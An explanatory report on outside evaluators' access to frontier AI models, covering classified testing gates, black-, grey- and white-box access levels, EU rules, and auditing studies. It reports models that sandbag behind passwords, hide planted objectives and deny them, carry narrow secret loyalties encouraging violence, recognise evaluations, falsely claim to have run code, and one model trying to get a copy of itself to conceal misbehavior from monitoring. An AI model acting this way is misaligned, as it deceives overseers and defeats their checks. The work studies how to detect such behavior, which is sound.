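# Restricted access to frontier AI models and secure facilities: what it costs safety research and government projects

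## Who studies frontier models from outside, and what stands in the way

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a few companies build them. Government bodies, nonprofits and universities also test and study them, mostly to learn whether the models could help someone do serious harm and whether their safeguards work. They need help from the developer to do this, and for some questions they also need substantial help from the government.

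Suppose a government team wants to test whether an unreleased model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Only a person who knows how such weapons work can tell a dangerous answer from one that is confident but wrong, and much of that knowledge is classified. The test therefore requires people with security clearances, a protected room and a government-approved computer, and the company that owns the model has to agree to all of it.

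The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear stockpile, has been testing AI models since April 2024, starting with Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already released. Its specialists "red teamed" the model, meaning they tried to break its safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

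After a year of such testing, NNSA and Anthropic set out to build a defense, but secrecy again limited what NNSA could share. It drew up a list of risk indicators, signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about reactors or medicine, and kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could receive. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a second AI system that labels conversations. Because Anthropic had to protect its users' data, by its account it generated hundreds of artificial prompts and let NNSA check the labels. On those prompts the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries and raised no false alarms. On real traffic it raised some, for instance over people discussing news from the Middle East, and a further step that reviews several flagged conversations together had to clear them. The classifier still seems to have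 been worth building, but neither side saw all of the other's evidence, and the artificial test made the classifier look more accurate than it was in real use.

### What outsiders want access to

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. When someone types a question, the computer turns the text into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic that use the weights. The intermediate results, called activations, differ with each question even though the weights stay the same. Researchers study activations to see what the model is doing as it produces an answer. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. It changes the weights, and therefore the model's behavior, and can remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do all of this without asking permission, which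 is the main reason developers guard them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Some open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, meet that standard. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the most advanced of them only several months behind closed models. Researchers don't need a developer's permission to study open-weight models, so the access problem concerns closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. These include the most capable models.

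Outsiders also want access for different purposes. A pre-release evaluation tests, by a fixed date, whether one model can do a specific dangerous thing and whether its safeguards hold, and the result informs the decision to release. Safety researchers study why models behave as they do and how to build safer ones, and their results should stay useful after any single model is replaced. An experiment by O'Brien and colleagues in 2025, cited in the Singapore document, shows how much the access needed can differ. The team filtered text about biological hazards out of a model's training data, then tried to teach the model the related abilities by fine-tuning. The filtered model resisted more than ten times as well as models protected by methods applied after training. The team could not have run this experiment by sending questions to a finished product, and a week with somebody's unreleased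 model would have been of little use to them. An evaluator can learn quite a lot from a week of asking questions, though not everything.

### The outside parties

The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and, according to NIST, became CAISI in June 2025. In 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though most writing about it uses the older name.

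CAISI works through voluntary agreements. Those with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024 and continue on revised terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. This matters a great deal when testing for dangerous abilities, because a refusal reveals little about what the model can do.

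NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the center's formal task as leading unclassified evaluations and coordinating with the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies. The May agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and experts from across government give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. It is less clear who directs the center. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press story that officials at the center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

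The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does comparable work for the British government. It mainly studies general-purpose language models, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Outside government, METR, a nonprofit, tests whether models could automate AI research, copy themselves beyond their owners' control or sabotage the work they are given. Apollo Research looks for covert and deceptive behavior. Other testers specialize in biology, hacking or "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists nine outside testers for one company, and the longest continuous access any of them had before a release was between two and three weeks.

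University groups mostly work with public products, published documents and open-weight models. Brundage and colleagues point out that most third-party assessment also relies on public information and public products. A few universities, however, run research centers for the federal government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes these two as independent assessors, partly because they already have secure facilities and technical staff.

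### Four gates

Outside researchers first need access to the model, which the developer controls. Access ranges from sending questions and reading answers to inspecting and altering the model's internals. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats information about the model and the time allowed for testing as separate parts of access. This is sensible because an evaluator can have extensive access to a model without knowing how its developer trained it, or have every document but only three days to read them. The terms are usually in one-off contracts that the public does not see. Brundage and colleagues note that developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what is published.

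Governments have begun to press for outside access to models, but so far only weakly. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what counts as appropriate. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross a secret threshold, and the government then asks participating developers to make those models available to it for up to 30 days before the first release to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same official helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

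The second barrier is the need for an accredited facility. Classified work must take place in a room or building that a government official has found to meet the security standard for that kind of material. The strictest common type is the sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF). A company or university may own and pay for such a room but cannot accredit it.

A personnel clearance is a government finding that someone may receive classified information up to a stated level. The person must also need the particular information for their work, and their employer usually needs its own clearance. These requirements apply to developers too, so if a model misbehaves inside a secure facility, the engineer who understands it best may not be allowed to go in and examine it.

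The last requirement is an approved computer system. Frontier models normally run in the developer's own cloud, on ordinary networks that are not allowed to carry classified material. Somebody has to make the model available on a protected system, and a government official has to sign an authority to operate, accepting the risk of running that system for that purpose.

A classified test requires all four gates to be open at the same time, and different offices open them on different timetables. Opening one doesn't open the others, so a researcher with a clearance and a developer contract may still have no accredited room to work in. The government doesn't fully control the last three gates, because whoever owns an accredited room has a say in who else may use it. Much outside work doesn't involve classified testing. From an ordinary office, METR can measure how well a model writes software,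 and a study of that kind needs only the developer's consent.

### How secret the material is

The difficulty of passing the last three gates depends on the information involved. US rules sort classified information by the harm its disclosure could reasonably be expected to do to national security: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Some material is also held in compartments, which only named groups of people can access. The usual example is information about intelligence sources and methods, which is labeled sensitive compartmented information. A Top Secret clearance does not by itself give anyone access to a compartment.

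A separate law, the Atomic Energy Act, classifies information about the design of nuclear weapons as Restricted Data, regardless of who produced it. If a model being tested works out a correct detail of weapon design from public sources, its answer may therefore be classified even though nobody gave it classified information, and the transcript then has to stay in the protected room.

Controlled unclassified information sits below all of this. It is material that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect even though it isn't classified, such as some technical data under export control. Nobody needs a clearance to read it, but the computers that hold it must meet security requirements, so a university project can run into the fourth gate even if it uses no classified documents.

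### Four kinds of cost

The most visible cost is money for rooms, computers and the staff to run them. Developers also pay people to set up safeguards and supervise the outside researchers. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may have few employees with experience in this work, and that those employees may have no time for it. The Federation of American Scientists considers the added expense of its proposal manageable because the research centers it names already have the resources they need. By the same reasoning, the expense is greatest for groups that have none of these resources.

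The second obstacle is time, which matters more here than in slower fields. If a frontier model is one no more than a year behind the best, a team that waits a year for a secure room may find that the model it planned to study no longer qualifies. The work itself also often has to fit into a very short window. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the published figures. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026, and CAISI had a one-week window. METR had more time with OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, receiving it four weeks before release and evaluating it over three. The European code of practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most serious risks. An AI model compiled the list and a person spot-checked it, so individual entries call for some caution, but Charnock and colleagues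 likewise report that UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The third effect is that some work never happens, which is the hardest to count because it rarely leaves a record. Apollo Research did leave one for Claude Opus 4.6. It expected that developing the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time, and it gave no formal assessment. A professor who never writes a proposal because the university has no cleared staff or secure room leaves no record. Any total based on invoices and waiting times will therefore understate the effect of the restrictions.

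Fourth, restricted access lowers confidence in the results. Evaluators can still finish and report their work, but the findings are weaker than they could have been. Charnock and colleagues argue that limited access can lead evaluators to miss a dangerous ability or overstate one. When evaluators have only the public product, its safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do, and limits on the number of queries can keep the results from reaching statistical significance. Suppose a model gives real help with a dangerous task once in every 1,000 attempts on average. An evaluator who can make 300 attempts will see no such help about 74 percent of the time. With 3,000 attempts, the chance of missing it falls to about 5 percent.

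To some extent, a developer can keep to its release date by giving evaluators less time, but their results are then less certain. Readers of the published evaluation often cannot tell that this has happened, because many reports do not disclose how long the testers had, and a report could say "no dangerous ability found" after either three days or three weeks of testing.

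## Levels of access to a model: black-box, grey-box and white-box

The value of a clean test result also depends on how much of the model the testers could see. Software engineers have long called a test black-box if testers can only feed a program inputs and check its outputs, and white-box if they can also read the code. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applied this distinction to AI models, and Charnock and colleagues built a more detailed scheme on it in January 2026.

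### What each level permits

With black-box access, evaluators can send the model inputs and read its outputs. They can run large sets of test questions, write prompts to get past its safeguards, or use a program to search for prompts that produce bad answers. They can also find a prompt that gets past an open-weight model's safeguards and then try it on the closed model. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way.

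Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals or some control over them. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Ordinary users see only the chosen token. An evaluator with grey-box access may see the probabilities (usually as logarithms, called "log-probabilities"), change the rule for picking tokens, or look at some of the activations. In the 2026 scheme, the evaluator may also see the safety filters' results and fine-tune the model on custom data.

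White-box access means that evaluators can inspect and change all of a model's internals, including gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how much a result would change if each input or weight shifted slightly. A program can use gradients to calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model most strongly toward a forbidden answer, so an attacker doesn't have to guess. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a person would be unlikely to try. Evaluators can also alter the activations directly to look for bad behavior that no known prompt triggers, and they can fine-tune the model with their own loss function, which is the formula that measures error during training.

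Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor with black-box access can collect conversations in which the model treats conservatives and liberals alike, but the model might treat them differently in other conversations. An auditor with white-box access can also test whether a classifier can distinguish conservative users from liberal ones using the model's activations. If it can't, the model probably lacks the information it would need to tailor its answers to the user's politics. That would be much stronger evidence against political sycophancy, although a weak classifier could miss information that is there.

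*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit and lists some advantages: it carries fewer risks than deeper access, the same tests work on any model regardless of its internals, and the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. I accept the last point only for inputs that someone has tried, and only if the model behaves the same way when it recognizes a test. METR (2026) observed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment while being evaluated.

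### Cases near the boundaries

Some developers give evaluators access to a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse requests. Evaluators who can only send it questions still have black-box access, because the level of access depends on what they can do with a model, not on which version they have. For measuring a dangerous ability, the version may well matter more than the level of access.

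Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often hide this "chain of thought" from ordinary users. The chain of thought is still text that the model produces, and Charnock and colleagues class raw access to it as black-box. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to match the computation that produced them. The value of a reasoning trace also depends on how the developer trained the model. METR credits OpenAI for not training against the chain of thought, since such training would pressure the model to conceal its intentions. Evaluators can't tell from the trace whether a model was trained this way, so the developer has to tell them.

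Researchers disagree about whether grey-box access includes fine-tuning. In 2024 Casper and colleagues listed fine-tuning among the methods that grey-box access does not permit. Charnock and colleagues place fine-tuning on custom data in the grey-box level and reserve white-box for evaluators who can also choose the loss function. This newer boundary fits commercial products better. OpenAI offered fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and customers who used it got a changed model without seeing its weights. But if a contract specifies only "grey-box access", the two sides may disagree about whether that includes fine-tuning.

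Full inspection on the developer's own servers is the hardest kind of access to classify. Casper and colleagues called it "de facto white-box" access but classed it as a very light grey, even though their own list allows evaluators every white-box technique except copying the weights. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) makes it a separate level. Whether evaluators can copy the weights matters little for the research but a lot for security. It therefore seems clearer to call this white-box access and to ask separately who holds a copy.

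### Sampling and output probabilities

A calculation shows what grey-box access can add. Suppose a model responds to a certain prompt with one specific harmful output once in 10,000 tries on average, so that p = 0.0001. The chance that one try misses it is 1 − p, and the chance that N independent tries all miss it is (1 − p)^N. For a 95 percent chance of seeing the output at least once, the chance of missing it has to fall to 5 percent:

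(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so N = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 29,956

The evaluator needs about 30,000 samples for a single prompt. When the output's probability p is small, the number of samples needed is close to 3/p, so an output ten times rarer takes ten times as many. Seeing no harmful output in 30,000 samples makes a rate above one in 10,000 unlikely, but it doesn't prove that the output never occurs. At a rate of one in 10,000, a product that received the prompt a million times a day would give the harmful output about 100 times a day.

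An evaluator who can see output probabilities and already knows the exact text can do this much faster. The evaluator feeds the model the prompt followed by the harmful text and reads the probability of each token in that text. If the text has five tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, their product is 0.0001, so one pass through the model gives the same figure of one in 10,000. The interface must be able to score text that the evaluator supplies, not just report probabilities for the tokens the model picked.

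Evaluators usually want to know how often a model gives any usable instructions for making a toxin, for example, rather than how likely it is to produce one exact text. To calculate this, they would have to add up the probabilities of all the texts that contain such instructions. Nobody can list them all, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible texts of 100 tokens. Each harmful text may be almost impossible on its own while together they add up to one in 10,000. Evaluators therefore have to go back to sampling, and somebody has to judge every sample. A chain of thought makes even the probability of one exact answer harder to calculate, because it depends on the reasoning before the answer, and many different chains can lead to the same answer.

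Probabilities help most when there are few possible answers, as in a multiple-choice test, because the evaluator can read the probability of each option instead of asking the question repeatedly. This reduces random variation, so Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer who can't give evaluators more time could partly compensate by sharing log-probabilities.

### Information and time

The other two dimensions of their scheme are information about the model and time for testing. Casper and colleagues had already coined the term "outside-the-box access" for access to such information, which covers the training data, how the developer deploys the model, the results of internal tests and the design of the safeguards. For each kind of information, Charnock and colleagues distinguish minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure. For training data, minimal disclosure means a list of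 the topics and sources that the developer left out and the dual-use topics (useful for both good and harm) that it kept. Substantial disclosure adds the share of dual-use material, and comprehensive disclosure includes a full breakdown of the data and a way to search it.

Developers can also give testers information that they couldn't get by querying the model. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR good black-box access: the finished model, a "railfree" version and raw chains of thought, all through an API. The company also answered a questionnaire and described incidents from its internal use of the model. In some of these, the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed, but warned that later models might simply become better at evading the company's monitoring. It said a traditional pre-release test can't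 determine whether that has happened, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

Short deadlines limit how well evaluators can use the access and information they're given. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build the software those tests need or repeat failed runs, so they fall back on methods they already have. Information from the developer can save some time. Working out the right settings for fine-tuning often takes weeks or months, as Casper and colleagues point out, and a developer who shares its own code spares evaluators that work. But information doesn't always help enough. A backdoor, which is a hidden trigger that switches on bad behavior, may be very hard to find from outside even with the entire training dataset.

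### Access levels AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues combine the three dimensions into Access Levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it. The "system prompt" in the table is the set of standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, including to helpful-only versions; raw chains of thought; safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning on custom data; control over sampling; log-probabilities; filter responses | All activations, gradients and logits; custom loss functions; direct testing of filters |
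| Information | Topics in the training data; system prompt; assertions about internal tests; design and performance of safeguards | Tool and sampling settings; detailed methods of internal tests | Breakdown of datasets; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

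The short names of the levels are only approximate. AL1 is officially paired with "minimal" information, but it includes safeguard details that the scheme elsewhere counts as substantial information. A partial view of the activations counts as grey-box access but is not in the AL2 list. An evaluation report would do better to name the actual methods than to give only a level.

AL3 goes beyond current practice, since Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators testing a closed model with white-box access. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach", and most of its parts have precedents. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety classifiers, together with documented weaknesses. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received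 systems at multiple stages of development. But the precedents come from different companies and different years, and a developer may find the whole package harder to provide than any one part. AL1 is not routine either, since an evaluator who gets only a week does not meet its time requirement, however good the rest of the access is.

Brundage and colleagues use similar initials for their AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which grade how much confidence an audit deserves. The higher levels cover the whole company, including its governance and its internal use of models. They regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible. An evaluator could have AL3 access to one model and still know too little about its developer to reach a high assurance level.

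### "Appropriate" access in the European code

According to the European Commission, the EU's code of practice is voluntary, but companies can rely on it to comply with the AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether by best practice, the state of the art or more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match their level AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods.

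The definition can also be read as setting one standard, fitness for the purpose, which a company may meet by any of the three means. The chapter's appendix on evaluations supports this reading. Among the things that testing teams should have "as appropriate", it lists activations, gradients and logits, all well beyond AL1. A company that offers only AL1 may therefore fall short if testers can't establish whether a particular risk exists by questioning the model alone. Charnock and colleagues themselves say that best practice won't necessarily be enough.

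Companies that sign the code agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless the model is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment, or an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, finds nobody qualified. After release, they must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards and any chains of thought. The company may normally delay publication of those evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days. The terms for testing before release can be stricter. Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR needed the company's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on non-public information.

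The code's guideline of at least 20 business days has to cover designing or adapting the tests, debugging and running them, and analyzing the results. Charnock and colleagues sometimes call this period a requirement, but the code gives it only as an example.

### How long evaluators actually get

In 2025, outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, at most a quarter of the time the European guide recommends. (Sonnet 4 came out before the final code, so for that model the guide is only a point of comparison.) METR came much closer to the recommended time with GPT-5. The clearest figures for 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6, show no improvement over Claude's 2025 figures. UK AISI had 15 percent of the recommended time and CAISI had about 25 percent. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that UK AISI had no time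 with Claude Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it in September 2026.

Other 2026 documents give less information about how long testers had access. METR lists what OpenAI provided for GPT-5.6 Sol but not how long the access lasted. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, the document that accompanies a new model, reports that METR's testing was consistent with Anthropic's own conclusion on automated AI research. Anthropic reports the same for Claude Fable 5.1. Neither statement gives a testing period.

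Developers can reasonably object to longer testing periods because a model may keep changing until shortly before release, so evaluators who start 20 business days early may test something different from the final product. The card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, suggests a way around this. Anthropic ran its slowest biological and chemical tests, which involved human experts and trial participants, on an earlier helpful-only snapshot of the model. It then used quick automated tests to check that the snapshot's relevant abilities were comparable to those of the released model. Outside evaluators could do the same. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview from February 24, after a 24-hour internal review, and there were 25 working days between then and the start of April. That was enough time for a test of the recommended length, provided Anthropic was willing to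 let outsiders use an unfinished model.

### What regulators can demand

The AI Act lets European regulators evaluate general-purpose models without the company's agreement. Under *Article 92*, the European Commission's AI Office may do this when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether the company complies with the Act, or to investigate EU-wide risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can then request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and must state its reasons and a deadline. Companies that refuse face fines. Companies also face fines for giving incomplete or misleading answers to earlier requests for information, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

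Article 92 leaves open how deep the access can go, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, is much more specific. The Commission may ask for the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model and the ability to inspect and modify the system while it runs. It may ask for everything the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging where necessary to keep an evaluation confidential. A company that could read the logs would learn the test questions. On paper this goes further than AL3, which doesn't include a copy of the weights.

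The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. When judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The people with the most experience of testing frontier models are likely to have had such contracts, because until now a contract has usually been the only way to get access to the models. The rule could therefore make the best-qualified experts harder to appoint, although it doesn't exclude them automatically.

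The AI Office can enforce the rules from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for older ones, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. Article 92 does not require every model to pass an evaluation before release. It also gives no right of access to nonprofit or university groups that the Commission hasn't appointed, so those groups still need the developer's consent.

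## What deeper access finds that questions alone miss

The argument for giving evaluators more than query access depends on the claim that an evaluator with deeper access is less likely to miss a dangerous ability or a hidden behavior than one with equal time and skill who can only query the model. Experiments can test this claim.

An evaluator with white-box access can ignore the model's internals and just ask questions, so the best result they can get is at least as good as with questions alone. But evaluators don't always make the best use of their access. Learning a new tool takes hours they could have spent on questions, and a misleading reading can send them after a problem that doesn't exist. A comparison of the two kinds of access also has to count false alarms, because an evaluator could avoid missing any dangerous model by calling every model dangerous.

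To test whether deeper access finds what questions alone miss, researchers usually plant a behavior or hide an ability in an open-weight model and see whether auditors find it. They then know the right answer, which nobody does for a real frontier model. But the result may depend on how they planted the behavior or hid the ability.

### Knowledge that training has hidden

Developers can train a model to "unlearn" a dangerous subject. Afterwards an evaluator needs to know whether the knowledge is gone or just hard to reach. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 65 versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been trained with eight methods to forget hazardous biology. The researchers attacked each version in 11 ways. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model by altering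 its activations, removing some of its weights or fine-tuning it.

The original model scored 70 percent on a multiple-choice test of the subject, where guessing would score about 25. The most successful unlearning method reduced this to 26 percent. The best prompt attack raised the score to only 28 percent, but the best tampering attack raised it to 66. An evaluator who could only write prompts would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was almost gone. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. Fine-tuning also did at least as well on 60 versions as an attack that UK AISI contributed but kept secret from the rest of the team.

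Fine-tuning may have retaught the models some of the biology, since some of the training text came from biology papers, but they recovered so quickly that this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. No fine-tuning attack used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, and against six of the eight methods, a single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. Tampering also took less computation than the leading prompt attacks, so extra effort doesn't explain the result.

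The finding matters less directly for a closed model that customers can't fine-tune, because a hidden ability in such a model becomes dangerous only if someone steals the weights or finds a prompt that brings it out. Tampering gives limited warning of such prompts. When Che and colleagues tried to predict how badly a model would fail under its worst prompt attack, adding tampering results to those of other prompt attacks raised the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

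All the models in the study were also built from a single model with 8 billion weights, far smaller than a frontier model. The most effective attack was fine-tuning, which needs only grey-box access, so the experiment supports letting evaluators fine-tune a closed model more strongly than it supports showing them its activations.

### Models that hold back

A model "sandbags" when it does worse on a test than it could. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest, led by UK AISI, in which a red team built sandbagging models and a blue team tried to identify them. The blue team of three or four people received five models. Two, Cedar and Oak, did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a kind of password. The other three did not sandbag, though the red team had given some of them odd behaviors that might look suspicious.

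In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's activations. The team judged one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models. It considered Cedar the only one fit to release, because Cedar imitated a smaller, weaker model so closely that its mistakes looked natural.

The probes had given a correct warning about Cedar. But they also reacted to harmless habits in other models, such as overusing double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on the warning.

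In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could fine-tune the models. The team trained them on a single correct answer to a test question and checked whether their scores jumped. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team raised its estimate of the chance that Cedar was sandbagging from 25 to 96 percent. The team also correctly judged one model honest, but it became less confident that Oak was sandbagging, though it was. It finished with two of the five models right, slightly below the two and a half that coin tosses would average.

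The extra time made this an unequal comparison, and the first phase already included some white-box access. Still, after 160 hours of other methods, the blue team had the wrong answer about Cedar, and training on one example corrected it. The team ran out of time to use its new access to train Oak on a solved hacking exercise. After the game, the researchers found that training on one such exercise raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

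Honest models sometimes improved too, one by 10 points on a science test. So fine-tuning is better at showing what a model can do than at showing that it was holding back. That may be enough for an evaluator who wants to measure a dangerous ability. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, but they warn that abilities may be easier to draw out of models made with the password method than out of real sandbaggers.

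### Behavior that appears only in certain situations

Finding a hidden behavior is harder than measuring a suspected ability, because the evaluator may not know what to look for. In a 2025 blind audit by Anthropic researchers, four teams with different access searched a model for a hidden objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it, but four teams are too few to separate the effects of access and skill. The *AuditBench* study replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an investigation as often as necessary.

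Researchers planted 14 behaviors, such as constant flattery or a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, in 56 models and trained the models not to admit to them. An auditing agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. With ordinary chat, it identified the planted behavior in 35.5 percent of runs. Tools that read or changed activations raised its average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four points on the models trained most thoroughly against confessing. Averaged over all the models, these tools made almost no difference. One of them, which pushes a model's activations toward honesty, made models confess to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

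The best tool was black-box and scored 58 percent. It had a second AI model write many opening passages for the target model to continue. When the agent had to write the passages itself, it scored no better than in a chat, partly because it did not use the tool in two thirds of the runs. The access was the same in both cases, so using it better raised the score by more than 20 percentage points. This is the most serious evidence against the claim that deeper access helps, at least with current tools and agents. On the hardest group of models, however, no tool of any kind beat the chat by more than 2.1 points.

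Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, had already found a similar pattern in models trained to keep a secret, such as the user's gender. Their best method was "prefilling", in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues. This worked more than 90 percent of the time in two of three settings. White-box tools also helped, but less. Public chat windows don't usually allow such techniques, some of which have the model write the user's side of the conversation. A developer could permit them without revealing any internals, so they are an easy way to improve on ordinary queries.

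Black-box methods do much worse when a behavior has a narrow trigger. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The models did this in about 70 percent of suitable conversations. When the auditor didn't know which politician to ask about, all five questioning techniques failed to expose the behavior in every model. When the auditor did know, no technique succeeded more than 17 percent of the time. Each figure comes from only 30 answers, so a result of zero can't rule out a true rate of just under 10 percent.

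The loyalty was detectable in the training data. An AI monitor that read samples of the data could identify harmful conversations even when they made up only about 3 percent of it, although the monitor made more mistakes as they became rarer. Lamerton and Roger tried no white-box tools, so their experiment supports outside-the-box access, such as access to training data, but doesn't show whether examining the model's activations would have helped.

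*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find a behavior without knowing its trigger. The researchers built five pairs of models. One model in each pair had an unwanted behavior, such as leaving out obvious risks, that appeared only when its instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. The researchers couldn't tell the two models in a pair apart using ten black-box attacks. They then fine-tuned both models on examples that showed the behavior openly, while allowing only a small share of the weights to change, usually 3 to 10 percent. The model that already had the behavior learned it faster. Both models learned it when too many weights could change, and neither did when too few could.

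The method also worked on a behavior that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When only 5 percent of the trainable weights could change, fine-tuning brought out this behavior 64 percent as strongly as unrestricted fine-tuning did. The figure was zero for two behaviors that a large search had failed to find in the model. The auditor still has to guess the behavior, and Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with others in a realistic audit. But the method needs only a modified fine-tuning service, so a developer could offer it without handing over the weights.

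### Internal tools that mislead

Planted behaviors can make white-box tools look better than they are. In an earlier draft of their study, Cywiński and colleagues trained some models on very narrow data, which left unusually clear traces of the planted secret in the activations. White-box tools then did unrealistically well on one kind of model, so the researchers retrained with unrelated conversations mixed in.

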